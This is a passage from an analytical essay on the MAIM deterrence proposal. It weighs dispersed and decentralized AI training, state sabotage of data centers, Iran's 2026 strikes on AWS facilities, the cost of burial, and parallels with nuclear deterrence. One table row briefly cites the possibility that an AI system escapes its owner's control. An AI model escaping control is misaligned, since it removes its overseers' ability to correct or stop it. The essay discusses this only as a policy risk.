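Epoch AI also expects companies to put off linking sites for as long as they can. A long-distance network can fail, it makes the software more complicated, and it may need permits from several states. A single campus can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene, is building a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that it says could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's analysts think that companies will prefer linked sites only above about 10 gigawatts, and that each site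 would still have hundreds of megawatts or more.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the low-communication method between its own facilities, training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. But the model was much smaller than the one in Nvidia's test, and training a model a hundred times larger would require exchanging a hundred times as much data.

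### Training over the open internet

Several groups have trained models on machines that belong to different owners and communicate over the public internet. The table compares three of their runs with two centralized ones. The operation counts are standard estimates, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, except for Grok 4's, which is derived from Epoch AI's comparisons.

| Model | Year | Training | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Operations |
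|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 2026 | Internet | 100 | 1.1 | 7×10²⁰ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Internet | 10 | 1,000 | 6×10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Internet | 72 | 1,100 | 5×10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Centralized | 70 | 2,000 | 8×10²³ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Centralized | not published | not published | 5×10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B is, by its developers' account, the largest completed training run over the internet, but it used about a thousandth of the computing that went into xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025. Lidin and colleagues report that it answered 67 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on most of the other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or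 2024.

About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, pretrained Covenant-72B on roughly 160 chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site can perform about 3×10²⁰ useful training operations a second. At that rate, it could do the same pretraining in under half an hour.

Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days to save money. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes how the company split the model into 16 parts and placed each part on a single GPU, instead of giving each participant a copy of the model. It ran three copies of this arrangement. The system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of the same chips in one place. The run shows that the method can handle a model of this size, but it used a thousandth of Covenant-72B's training text, too little to show whether the finished model would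 be any good.

Quality has varied a lot between these projects. Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, scored 24 percent on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' comparison, about what guessing would achieve on a four-option test. *Agora* (2026), a more recent project that trained over the internet, used a model with only 8 billion weights because the project was meant to show that its system could sustain a realistic run.

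Epoch AI calculates that the computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch's analyst doubts the trends will last that long. The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, which simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has some $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy about one gigawatt of AI computing. The analyst concludes that decentralized training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't match frontier developers this decade.

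That forecast applies less to governments. Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible at the frontier but doubts whether volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips. A government that already controls enough chips doesn't have this problem, but it would still lose efficiency and have to train at a scale nobody has tested.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers train frontier models with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, and the copies of the model that generate them don't have to communicate with each other. Each copy needs a fairly recent version of the weights and a way to send back its results. Epoch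 AI reports that the copies' weights are often two to five updates out of date.

The largest internet run of this kind that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025 was INTELLECT-2, by the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights, using four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the weights. Prime Intellect started from a model that Alibaba had already released, so it didn't have to do the pretraining. It trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

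The largest centralized runs are far bigger than distributed ones. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. A developer with such a cluster will naturally use it, so its use doesn't show that reinforcement learning requires one.

Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that training has changed from a single huge job into several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that its network can allocate this work among linked sites. Epoch AI also expects much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to these tasks, which it says would be easier to divide than pretraining. This would help a developer pretrain openly at a known site and do the more worrying work elsewhere.

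### Monitoring dispersed computing

Epoch AI considers large data centers easy to track even if a company links several of them. Rahman's paper examines a developer that uses many small sites instead, each below the size at which a proposed international agreement would require registration.

He concludes that such a developer could exceed every computing threshold in existing or proposed regulation, and that current technical countermeasures would not be enough to stop it. He thinks regulators could regain the ability to detect dispersed training by combining a chip registry with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Under MAIM, a rival would have to rely on intelligence work alone.

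But the thresholds are low compared with the frontier. The highest is 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of what Grok 4 used. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of that size would produce a model no better than one from a centralized run of about 2×10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Averaging so many copies of the model wastes computing, and small sites can't hold a model large enough to make good use of what remains. Rahman writes that dispersed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier, but his figures support this only if better algorithms make up most of the difference. He warns that his estimates are very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations, because the experiments behind them used no more than 16 copies and models of no more than 16 billion weights.

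He gives the developer a lot of time, too. A training run that takes too long is pointless, because a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and finish first. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run as:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. He assumes an agreement that slows all three, which gives about two years. At today's rates the same formula gives four and a half months. MAIM does not slow anybody's progress until an attack happens, so a dispersed project would have to finish in about a fifth of the time, which means using about five times as many chips. Rahman notes that even six-month runs would exceed the regulatory thresholds by a wide margin, but a state trying to overtake its rivals has to beat the frontier.

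### Ten sites instead of one

Suppose a rival has a 90 percent chance of finding a given training site and a 90 percent chance of disabling it once found. If the whole project is at that site, the rival has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of stopping it.

Suppose the developer divides the project among ten sites, the rival has an 81 percent chance of disabling each one, and the outcomes are independent. If training continues as long as any site survives, the rival has to disable all ten to stop it. The chance of that is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 percent.

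If losing any one site stops the run, all ten attacks must fail for the project to survive. The probability of that is 0.19¹⁰, or about one in 16 million. Dispersal would then make the project much easier to stop.

Ordinary frontier training is usually less fragile than this. The failure of one chip can stall every other chip in the system, as Douillard and colleagues explain, but the stall is usually temporary because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can restart the run on the remaining machines. Google already has software that reorganizes a run around failed chips automatically. A company that lost one of its linked campuses would probably lose some time, but its only lasting loss would be that campus's computing power.

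Google's newer system is close to the robust case. In tests it continued training after losing whole groups of chips, and resumed using them when they returned. Douillard and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 27 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when it reorganized automatically after failures and 88 percent when the chips were split into eight independent groups. They built the system to cope with accidental failures, but its ability to keep training would also help against sabotage. So far Google has described using it only for models far smaller than those at the frontier.

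Even in the robust case, the 12 percent chance of losing all ten sites makes dispersal look more protective than it is, because a saboteur doesn't need to disable every site. On average the saboteur still destroys 81 percent of the computing power, whether it is in one place or ten. Dispersal mostly replaces a gamble between total loss and no loss with a near-certainty of heavy loss. With ten sites, there is a 71 percent chance that at least eight are disabled. Any survivors would then need at least 15 months to do what all ten could have done in three. For a state racing a rival whose own data centers are intact, that delay might be as bad as losing everything.

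The figures also depend on the outcomes being independent. Ten campuses that belong to one company share staff, software and a network, so a spy who found one might find them all, and one cyberattack might reach several. If all ten always survived or were disabled together, the chance of losing them all would return to 81 percent. But ten smaller sites would each be harder to find than one large one. If the rival's chance of disabling each fell to 50 percent and the outcomes were independent, the chance of disabling all ten would be about one in a thousand, and on average half the computing power would survive.

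### How long large sites will remain necessary

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development depends less and less on centralized locations, and that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training to another. MAIM's defenders see dispersal as a problem for the future. The sympathetic commenter below the article wrote that all current large-scale development is "credibly vulnerable to severe disruption by states", and that states should try to preserve this vulnerability if AI comes to need less computing, or less of it in one place.

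The evidence so far on pretraining over the open internet favors MAIM's defenders. The best completed run is about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's and produced a model comparable to one from 2023. Wildeford and Delaney's point about moving the work is stronger, because moving it needs no new technology. A developer with a saved copy of its weights could continue at another large data center if it could get access to one, and the public record alone includes 96 sites. A rival would have to be ready to disable the replacements as well. These would still be large sites that it could find, so the difficulty is the number of attacks, not visibility.

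Reinforcement learning is the part of training most likely to bear out the critics' claim soon. It makes up a growing share of training, already works across hundreds of scattered machines, and needs a large site mainly to pretrain the model it starts from. Nobody has demonstrated dispersed reinforcement learning at the frontier, but the obstacles are smaller than for pretraining.

Most forecasts that large campuses will remain dominant assume developers choose them for cost and convenience. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations would need about three times the hardware spending of a centralized one. A company with no fear of attack has no reason to pay that, but a government might think it worth paying if it believed a rival was ready to destroy its largest training site. A credible threat of sabotage would therefore encourage dispersal, which makes sabotage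 harder.

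## Whether a known site can be credibly threatened or protected

A rival that has found a training site must still be able to disable it and be willing to accept the consequences. MIRI calls these conditions capability and will, and an attack that meets one tends to fall short on the other. Quiet sabotage carries little risk for the attacker but may do little damage, whereas a missile strike can destroy a building but can also start a war.

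### The means to disable a site

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way. They cite no study for this, but a data center can't move, and the defender has to stop almost every weapon. If a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each weapon, independently of the others, and the attacker launches 20, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20, the defense would need about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one. On a large campus, though, a single weapon that got through might damage only one of several buildings.

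Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary because most AI companies are easy to break into. They write that an intelligence agency needs only an undisclosed flaw in an office messaging program or a phone to spy on a company. Insiders or hackers could then spoil a training run without anyone noticing. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame bad luck.

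MIRI thinks developers would probably notice interference long before a pretraining run ended, because they track the model's performance closely. They could then return to the last good copy of the weights and lose only the work done since.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, as a precedent for covert sabotage. MIRI points out that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips would be harder to reach because they may differ in type and belong to several organizations, and operators who noticed an attack could limit it by switching off the power. If a site lost 11 percent of its chips, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. MIRI sees a similar difficulty for missiles and drones, which would have to hit enough of a developer's hardware to matter.

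MIRI's reply applies best to damage that developers can measure. It applies less well to a fault that doesn't change the usual test scores, or to an intruder who still has access after the restart. Neither side can cite a known case of a government sabotaging a frontier training run.

### From denial to punishment

MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it. Some of its evidence comes from two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In these games, the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both have continued more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but calls this "obviously a limited sample". The organizers' and players' assumptions also determine how much damage an attack does in these games,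 so the exercises are better evidence of how people expect governments to behave than of what sabotage would do to a data center.

A simple model shows the effect of repeated delays. If a developer loses *d* months to sabotage for every *t* months of useful work, it advances at this fraction of its normal speed:

speed = *t* ÷ (*t* + *d*)

If a project loses two months to sabotage for every six months of work, it advances at 75 percent of its normal speed, and two years of work takes 32 months. To stop the project altogether, the attacker would have to undo work as fast as the developer did it, for as long as the developer kept trying.

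Delay can still greatly help a rival that is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so sabotage that delayed American developers by more than six months would have let China catch up, provided its own projects were undamaged. If each country slowed the other to 75 percent of its normal speed, a six-month American lead would become an eight-month lead. Mutual sabotage would give both countries more time but would not remove the advantage that the follower feared.

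MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a state that expected to gain permanent dominance by finishing its AI project. The threat would have to include something worse, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI or even general war, which is the last step on MAIM's escalation ladder. The threatening state would then rely on punishment instead of denial, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

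Adding punishment to the calculation in the first section shows why a state might be tempted to do this. A state that bids for dominance gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *C* if rivals stop it, which happens with probability *s*. Suppose it also expects a punishment *P* with probability *q*, whether or not the bid succeeds. A state that weighs averages holds back if:

*sC* + *qP* > (1 − *s*)*G*

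If *G* is nine times *C* and sabotage works 60 percent of the time, sabotage alone does not deter the bid, because the state still expects to gain three times *C*. A punishment that was certain to follow would have to impose a loss of more than three times *C*. If the state saw only a 10 percent chance that its rival would carry out the punishment, the loss would have to be more than 30 times *C*. Punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage, but a threat to start a wider war over a data center is harder to believe.

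### The will to strike

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM's threats is that other threats can deter them, since a government that attacks a rival's data center risks retaliation. According to them, the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders would have to consider that risk before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Wildeford and Delaney think those leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

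The policy is vague, however. A cyberattack that ruined a training run would kill nobody and might not count as damaging enough. A nuclear response would also expose American cities to Chinese nuclear weapons, so Beijing could doubt that threat for much the same reason Washington could doubt a Chinese threat to bomb a data center. The policy makes a very destructive attack more dangerous for China, but it probably does little to discourage mild sabotage.

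A government's willingness to take such risks also depends on how sure it is of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state would believe its survival was at stake. Wildeford and Delaney reply that its leaders would need to be highly confident that superintelligence would be decisive and that the rival was about to get it. Poor visibility therefore makes a state less willing to act, as well as less able to act in time. A leader who is 60 percent sure that a foreign data center is running an intelligence recursion sees a 40 percent chance that an attack would risk war over ordinary software work.

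Governments regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and a missile attack on a data center as outrageous, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney write that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating frontier training runs or large data centers as acts of war.

An attacker could avoid retaliation by concealing its role, but then its attack would not work as a warning, because a developer that blames a ruined run on faulty software has no reason to fear another attempt. The sympathetic commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that the victim of a missile strike would know who had launched it, which makes the strike a clear signal but also exposes the attacker to a counterattack. MIRI suggests that a state could escalate gradually to show its determination. This might help, although each step would also give the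 other side an occasion to retaliate.

The threatened state can try to make attacks on its data centers look too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects, and makes it hard for rivals to judge its progress or decide where to strike. They call the strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about red lines and escalation. The commenter calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" because it protects a data center without physical fortification, and considers it plausible but destabilizing.

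### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone exploded near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran in February, and Iran was responding with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the data center attacks the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

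AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from fire suppression. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. Customers can spread their work across the zones so that it continues if one fails. The March attacks knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Several large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem reported disruptions.

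*Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (Associated Press, in WTOP News, 2026) describes the strikes' effects as localized and limited. By contrast, earlier AWS software failures had spread around the world. Amazon advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The damage exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. On September 15, more than six months after the first attacks, the company said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had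 already moved, using backups where they had them. AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain data center because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that the military keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, though the attacks might have affected contractors' less sensitive data.

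On April 3 the Guards published their video about the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The threat was conditional, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A military spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, said that if the United States continued to threaten Iranian infrastructure such as power plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology facilities across the region that had American shareholders. Reuters reported in September that the campus's exact location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location. The video is therefore somewhat better evidence of Iranian intelligence gathering than one would expect for a publicly announced campus.

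Iran and the United States signed a 14-point ceasefire in June, but it soon collapsed. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said on Iranian state television that more than $2 trillion of US-linked technology infrastructure in the region was at risk. According to ENTER.CO's *Irán amenaza con atacar los Data Centers de IA de EE. UU*, he said Iran had not yet made these assets targets but would destroy many of them if war broke out.

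On November 30, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* a further warning from Rezaei, who told CNN that attacks on data centers could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if American strikes resumed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

### How far the Gulf case applies to great powers

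The Gulf attacks support the MAIM paper's claim that data centers are physically vulnerable. Iran damaged three in a day with drones, which are much slower than hypersonic missiles. Commercial data centers have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these can't stop aircraft. Gulf governments intercepted some Iranian weapons, but enough got through to cause lasting damage.

The attacks also raise doubts about how well dispersal protects data centers. AWS keeps the zones of a region up to 100 kilometers apart so that one accident doesn't disable them all. This works against fires and power failures, which rarely happen in several places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several zones together, as Iran did when it disabled two of the three Emirati zones. Sites on different continents would be harder for one attacker to reach.

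The recovery is evidence for MIRI's view that attacks mostly delay AI projects. Customers with copies of their data carried on in other regions, much as an AI developer could restart from saved weights. But a frontier developer might need several hundred megawatts that somebody else was already using, while a bank needs only a small part of another data center. The AWS regions had not fully recovered after six months, which is about as long as the lead Wildeford and Delaney attributed to the United States. Repairs to a training site might go faster in peacetime, when the operator did not fear further attacks.

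Iran's attacks on data centers are poor evidence of what a great power would be willing to do. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it risked much less by adding data centers to its targets than China would by attacking one in peacetime. The sites Iran attacked were also in smaller neighboring states, whereas most of the largest known training sites are in the United States, a nuclear power.

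Iran also had a different purpose from a state enforcing MAIM. It said it attacked the Bahrain site because the American military used it, and it threatened Stargate to discourage American strikes on Iran. It did not claim in either case to be stopping an AI project. For Iran, the Stargate campus is a valuable American asset within range, and damaging it would be a punishment. China could use American data centers in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan, regardless of what the computers were doing.

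Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, doubts that Iran could do the economic damage it threatens. The American AI industry does not depend entirely on the Middle East, and the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the global data center market by 2030. Attacks on civilian technology would also widen the war and damage Iran's relations with its neighbors. A threat to a few foreign sites, like a threat to one site in a dispersed project, is limited because the owner can bear the loss if most of its computers are elsewhere.

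### The cost of burial and air defense

The UAE government responded by redesigning its data centers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, is based on interviews with six anonymous people familiar with the plans. The original plan was for a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Four of the sources said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster, would continue largely as planned, with some added protection against aerial attack.

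Officials were considering building some of the data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Other likely measures included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience.

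The Emirati project is the closest thing to a test of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that burying data centers is too slow and expensive to be practical. They write that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They give no source for either figure and do not specify the data center's size. Reuters could not determine how the Emirati changes would affect costs or schedules, so the figures cannot yet be checked against the project.

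The cost figure is plausible for a very large project. Reuters puts the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus at $30 billion, so five gigawatts at that price would cost $150 billion. If a third of that pays for buildings, power and cooling and the rest for computers, and burial multiplies the non-computer costs by three to five, the total would be $250 billion to $350 billion. A single buried gigawatt would cost $50 billion to $70 billion, which a wealthy government could afford. The multiplier comes from the paper's estimate of construction time, so the actual cost of burial could be quite different.

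A government with $150 billion to spend could therefore build five gigawatts above ground or between 2.1 and 3 gigawatts below. In the previous section's example, an attack destroys 81 percent of the computing above ground. If it would destroy only 30 percent below ground, burial would leave the government with more computing on average only if the chance of an attack was above about 63 percent at the lower price for burial, or 84 percent at the higher one, so a government that thought an attack unlikely would build above ground.

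Time is probably the greater obstacle. The sites in Epoch AI's early records took between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so underground construction that was three to five times slower would take between three and 18 years. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be 12 times today's level after three years. Even if it were built in three years, a buried data center that matched today's record would therefore open with a twelfth of the power of the largest site at that time. Hendrycks and colleagues add that enlarging an underground site tenfold afterwards would be prohibitively difficult.

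Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put smaller data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, according to Reuters. The Lefdal Mine data center in Norway opened in a former olivine mine in 2017 and uses cold water from a fjord for cooling. Few places have an existing cavern beside cold water, and these projects reveal little about the cost of digging a new one for a gigawatt of chips. But they show that a state could quickly protect a modest site. A site that size might be enough for the automated research that a developer could run on fewer chips after training a model elsewhere.

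Burial also does not make a site invulnerable. In June 2025 American bombers attacked Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow with bombs made for deeply buried targets. Few states have such weapons, so burial reduces the number of possible attackers, but it might not stop the United States. An underground data center also needs electricity from outside and a way to release its heat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that insiders and hackers would remain a danger, and that rivals could sabotage the project during its long construction or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

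How useful the Emirati measures are therefore depends on the attacker. Interceptors and stronger concrete could stop many Iranian drones but might do little against a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that neither the United States nor China could make its largest training sites safe from the other in the next few years. Their argument is weaker for smaller sites and less capable attackers, and even partial protection would make a rival less sure that an attack would succeed. The next section considers how such protection affects the risk of war.

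### Security against thieves, access for rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to protect their models' weights from terrorists, but they also expect rival governments to learn about dangerous projects by spying on the same developers. Measures against theft, such as stricter control of employees' devices and fewer people with access to the weights, would also keep out many spies.

A developer might aim for security that defeats criminals but not the best intelligence agencies. That could achieve both goals for a time, because major governments have far more skill and money than other attackers. But a foreign agency that can read a developer's internal messages may also be able to copy the model. Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to. Once it had a copy, the safety of the weights would depend on Chinese security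 too.

Criminals may also become as capable of cyberattacks as governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could let novices carry out attacks that now require a government's expertise. If that happens, a developer will have to defend itself against terrorists as strictly as against a foreign intelligence service, and those defenses will stop the foreign service from seeing the project.

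The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model narrows the gap between two countries, and that a country that has caught up has less reason to bomb its rival's data centers. On this reasoning, weak security makes MAIM's threats less necessary as well as easier to carry out. But weak security also lets a dangerous model spread, which the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, is meant to prevent. And no developer will willingly leave its most valuable product exposed for the sake of international stability.

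Tighter security would also change what a rival could threaten. The milder attacks on the escalation ladder rely on hackers and insiders, and good security stops these attacks first. The commenter lists heavily secured projects and hardened ones among the developments that could end the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends. A rival that could no longer spy on a project or tamper with it would still have its missiles, but it would have less information when deciding whether to use them.

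Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilizing models. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". A rival could then check the project without its own agents getting a chance to steal the weights. Unlike spying, such an inspection would require the developer's permission.

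## Whether hiding and protecting data centers would make conflict more likely

Nuclear powers hide some of their most important weapons, and strategists usually think these hidden weapons make war less likely. Under MAIM, governments would instead have to leave their largest training sites where rivals can see and damage them.

### What each standoff keeps safe

To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs enough of its weapons to survive that it can still destroy the attacker's cities. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore put missiles in reinforced silos and on submarines, which are very hard to find. Weapons that an enemy could easily destroy endanger both sides, because in a crisis their owner might fire them for fear of losing them.

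The cities themselves stayed exposed. In the 1960s both countries were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. A country with a good system might have hoped to attack first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two small ABM sites, later reduced to one. Both governments also promised not to hide anything in a way that would keep the other's satellites from checking compliance.

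Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centers. They worry that "rumors alone" of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

In the analogy with nuclear deterrence, data centers correspond to cities rather than missiles. Each side threatens the other's data centers, and the things that must survive are the means of attacking them, such as spies, hackers and missiles. It is therefore consistent to want hidden submarines and exposed data centers, because hiding submarines preserves a country's ability to retaliate, while building a training site inside a mountain puts it out of reach of attack.

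The analogy with the ABM Treaty is weaker in other ways. ABM radars and interceptors had one purpose, so diplomats could define and count them. Concrete, guards and strict network security have many ordinary uses, and the Emirati government is considering underground data centers because of Iranian drones, not to seek dominance. Nuclear deterrence also survived the United States' withdrawal from the treaty in 2002, because American defenses could still stop only a small part of Russia's arsenal. Under MAIM, a state might need to protect only one sufficiently large project to escape the threat of sabotage.

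Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization that advises the US government, goes further. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM turns a constant threat of striking first into a doctrine. The next section examines his proposal that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure.

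Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters. They describe MAIM as preemption, comparable to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say it does not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate, or even on the victim knowing who sabotaged its project. This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, but it also means that MAIM's supporters can no longer cite their most encouraging precedent, the absence of nuclear war since 1945. By contrast, states have repeatedly bombed each other's suspected weapons programs, and the targets, such as Iraq and Syria, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

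### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and that it is uncertain whether MAIM has the other three.

| Feature | In nuclear deterrence | Under MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Gradual AI progress has no equivalent event | Lacking |
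| Visibility | The victim sees missiles coming in time to react | A project may be secret, and an open one is hard to assess | Lacking |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Lacking |
| Surviving ability to retaliate | Some weapons outlast any first strike | Future AI attacks might break the defenses | Uncertain |
| Successful retaliation | The attacker cannot intercept the response | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Uncertain |
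| Control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape its owner | Uncertain |
| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of this | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Lacking |

The comparison overstates MAIM's problems in places. Wildeford and Delaney's remarks on attribution are about attacks by AI systems, not the attacks on AI projects that MAIM involves. The sympathetic commenter below their article makes this objection and adds that a state whose project has been sabotaged can generally still sabotage its rival's. The danger of losing control of an AI system also gives rivals a reason to intervene, which supports MAIM's account of their motives.

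The problems with red lines, visibility, reliable sabotage and mutual understanding are more serious. Hiding a site makes it harder to see, hardening it makes sabotage less reliable, and both make it harder for each government to know what the other believes.

In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney mention a closer comparison for MAIM. For countries outside the five official nuclear-weapon states, the red line is building a nuclear weapon, not launching one, and MAIM is likewise meant to prevent acquisition. Wildeford and Delaney call the nuclear line "quite clear and visible", which seems generous, given that American agencies took about six years to identify Syria's reactor. But Syria, Iraq and Iran are better guides than the Cold War to how governments behave when they suspect a hidden project.

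### When an attack would seem worthwhile

Suppose a government is considering an attack on a foreign training site. Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous, *s* the chance that the attack would stop it, *L* the loss if the government leaves a dangerous project alone, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If the government does nothing, it loses *p* × *L* on average. If it attacks, it pays *C* and still loses *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Attacking is therefore better on average if:

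*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, an attack that is certain to work is worthwhile when *p* is above 20 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, *p* has to be above 40 percent.

A government following this rule would often attack harmless projects. At the 20 percent threshold, it expects the project to be harmless four times out of five, and at the 40 percent threshold, three times out of five. It attacks anyway because it thinks leaving a dangerous project alone would be much worse than attacking a harmless one.

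Secrecy can raise *p*, because an owner that keeps outsiders away seems to have something to hide. It can also lower *s*, because the attacker may not know what to hit. The table uses invented figures to show how these effects might combine at one site, with *L* at 100 and *C* at 20.

| State of the site | *p* | *s* | *p* × *s* × *L* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with ordinary security | 10% | 0.9 | 9 | No |
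| Closed to outsiders | 30% | 0.8 | 24 | Yes |
| Closed, and the owner has begun to bury it | 40% | 0.9 | 36 | Yes |
| Buried and finished | 40% | 0.4 | 16 | No |

In this example, a fully protected site is safer from attack than a half-protected one, and an open site is safer than either. A site that nobody suspects would be safer still, since *p* would be close to zero, but its owner could not be sure of that. The last row might no longer hold if the rival became more frightened. At 50 percent suspicion, the product would reach 20, where the two choices are equal.

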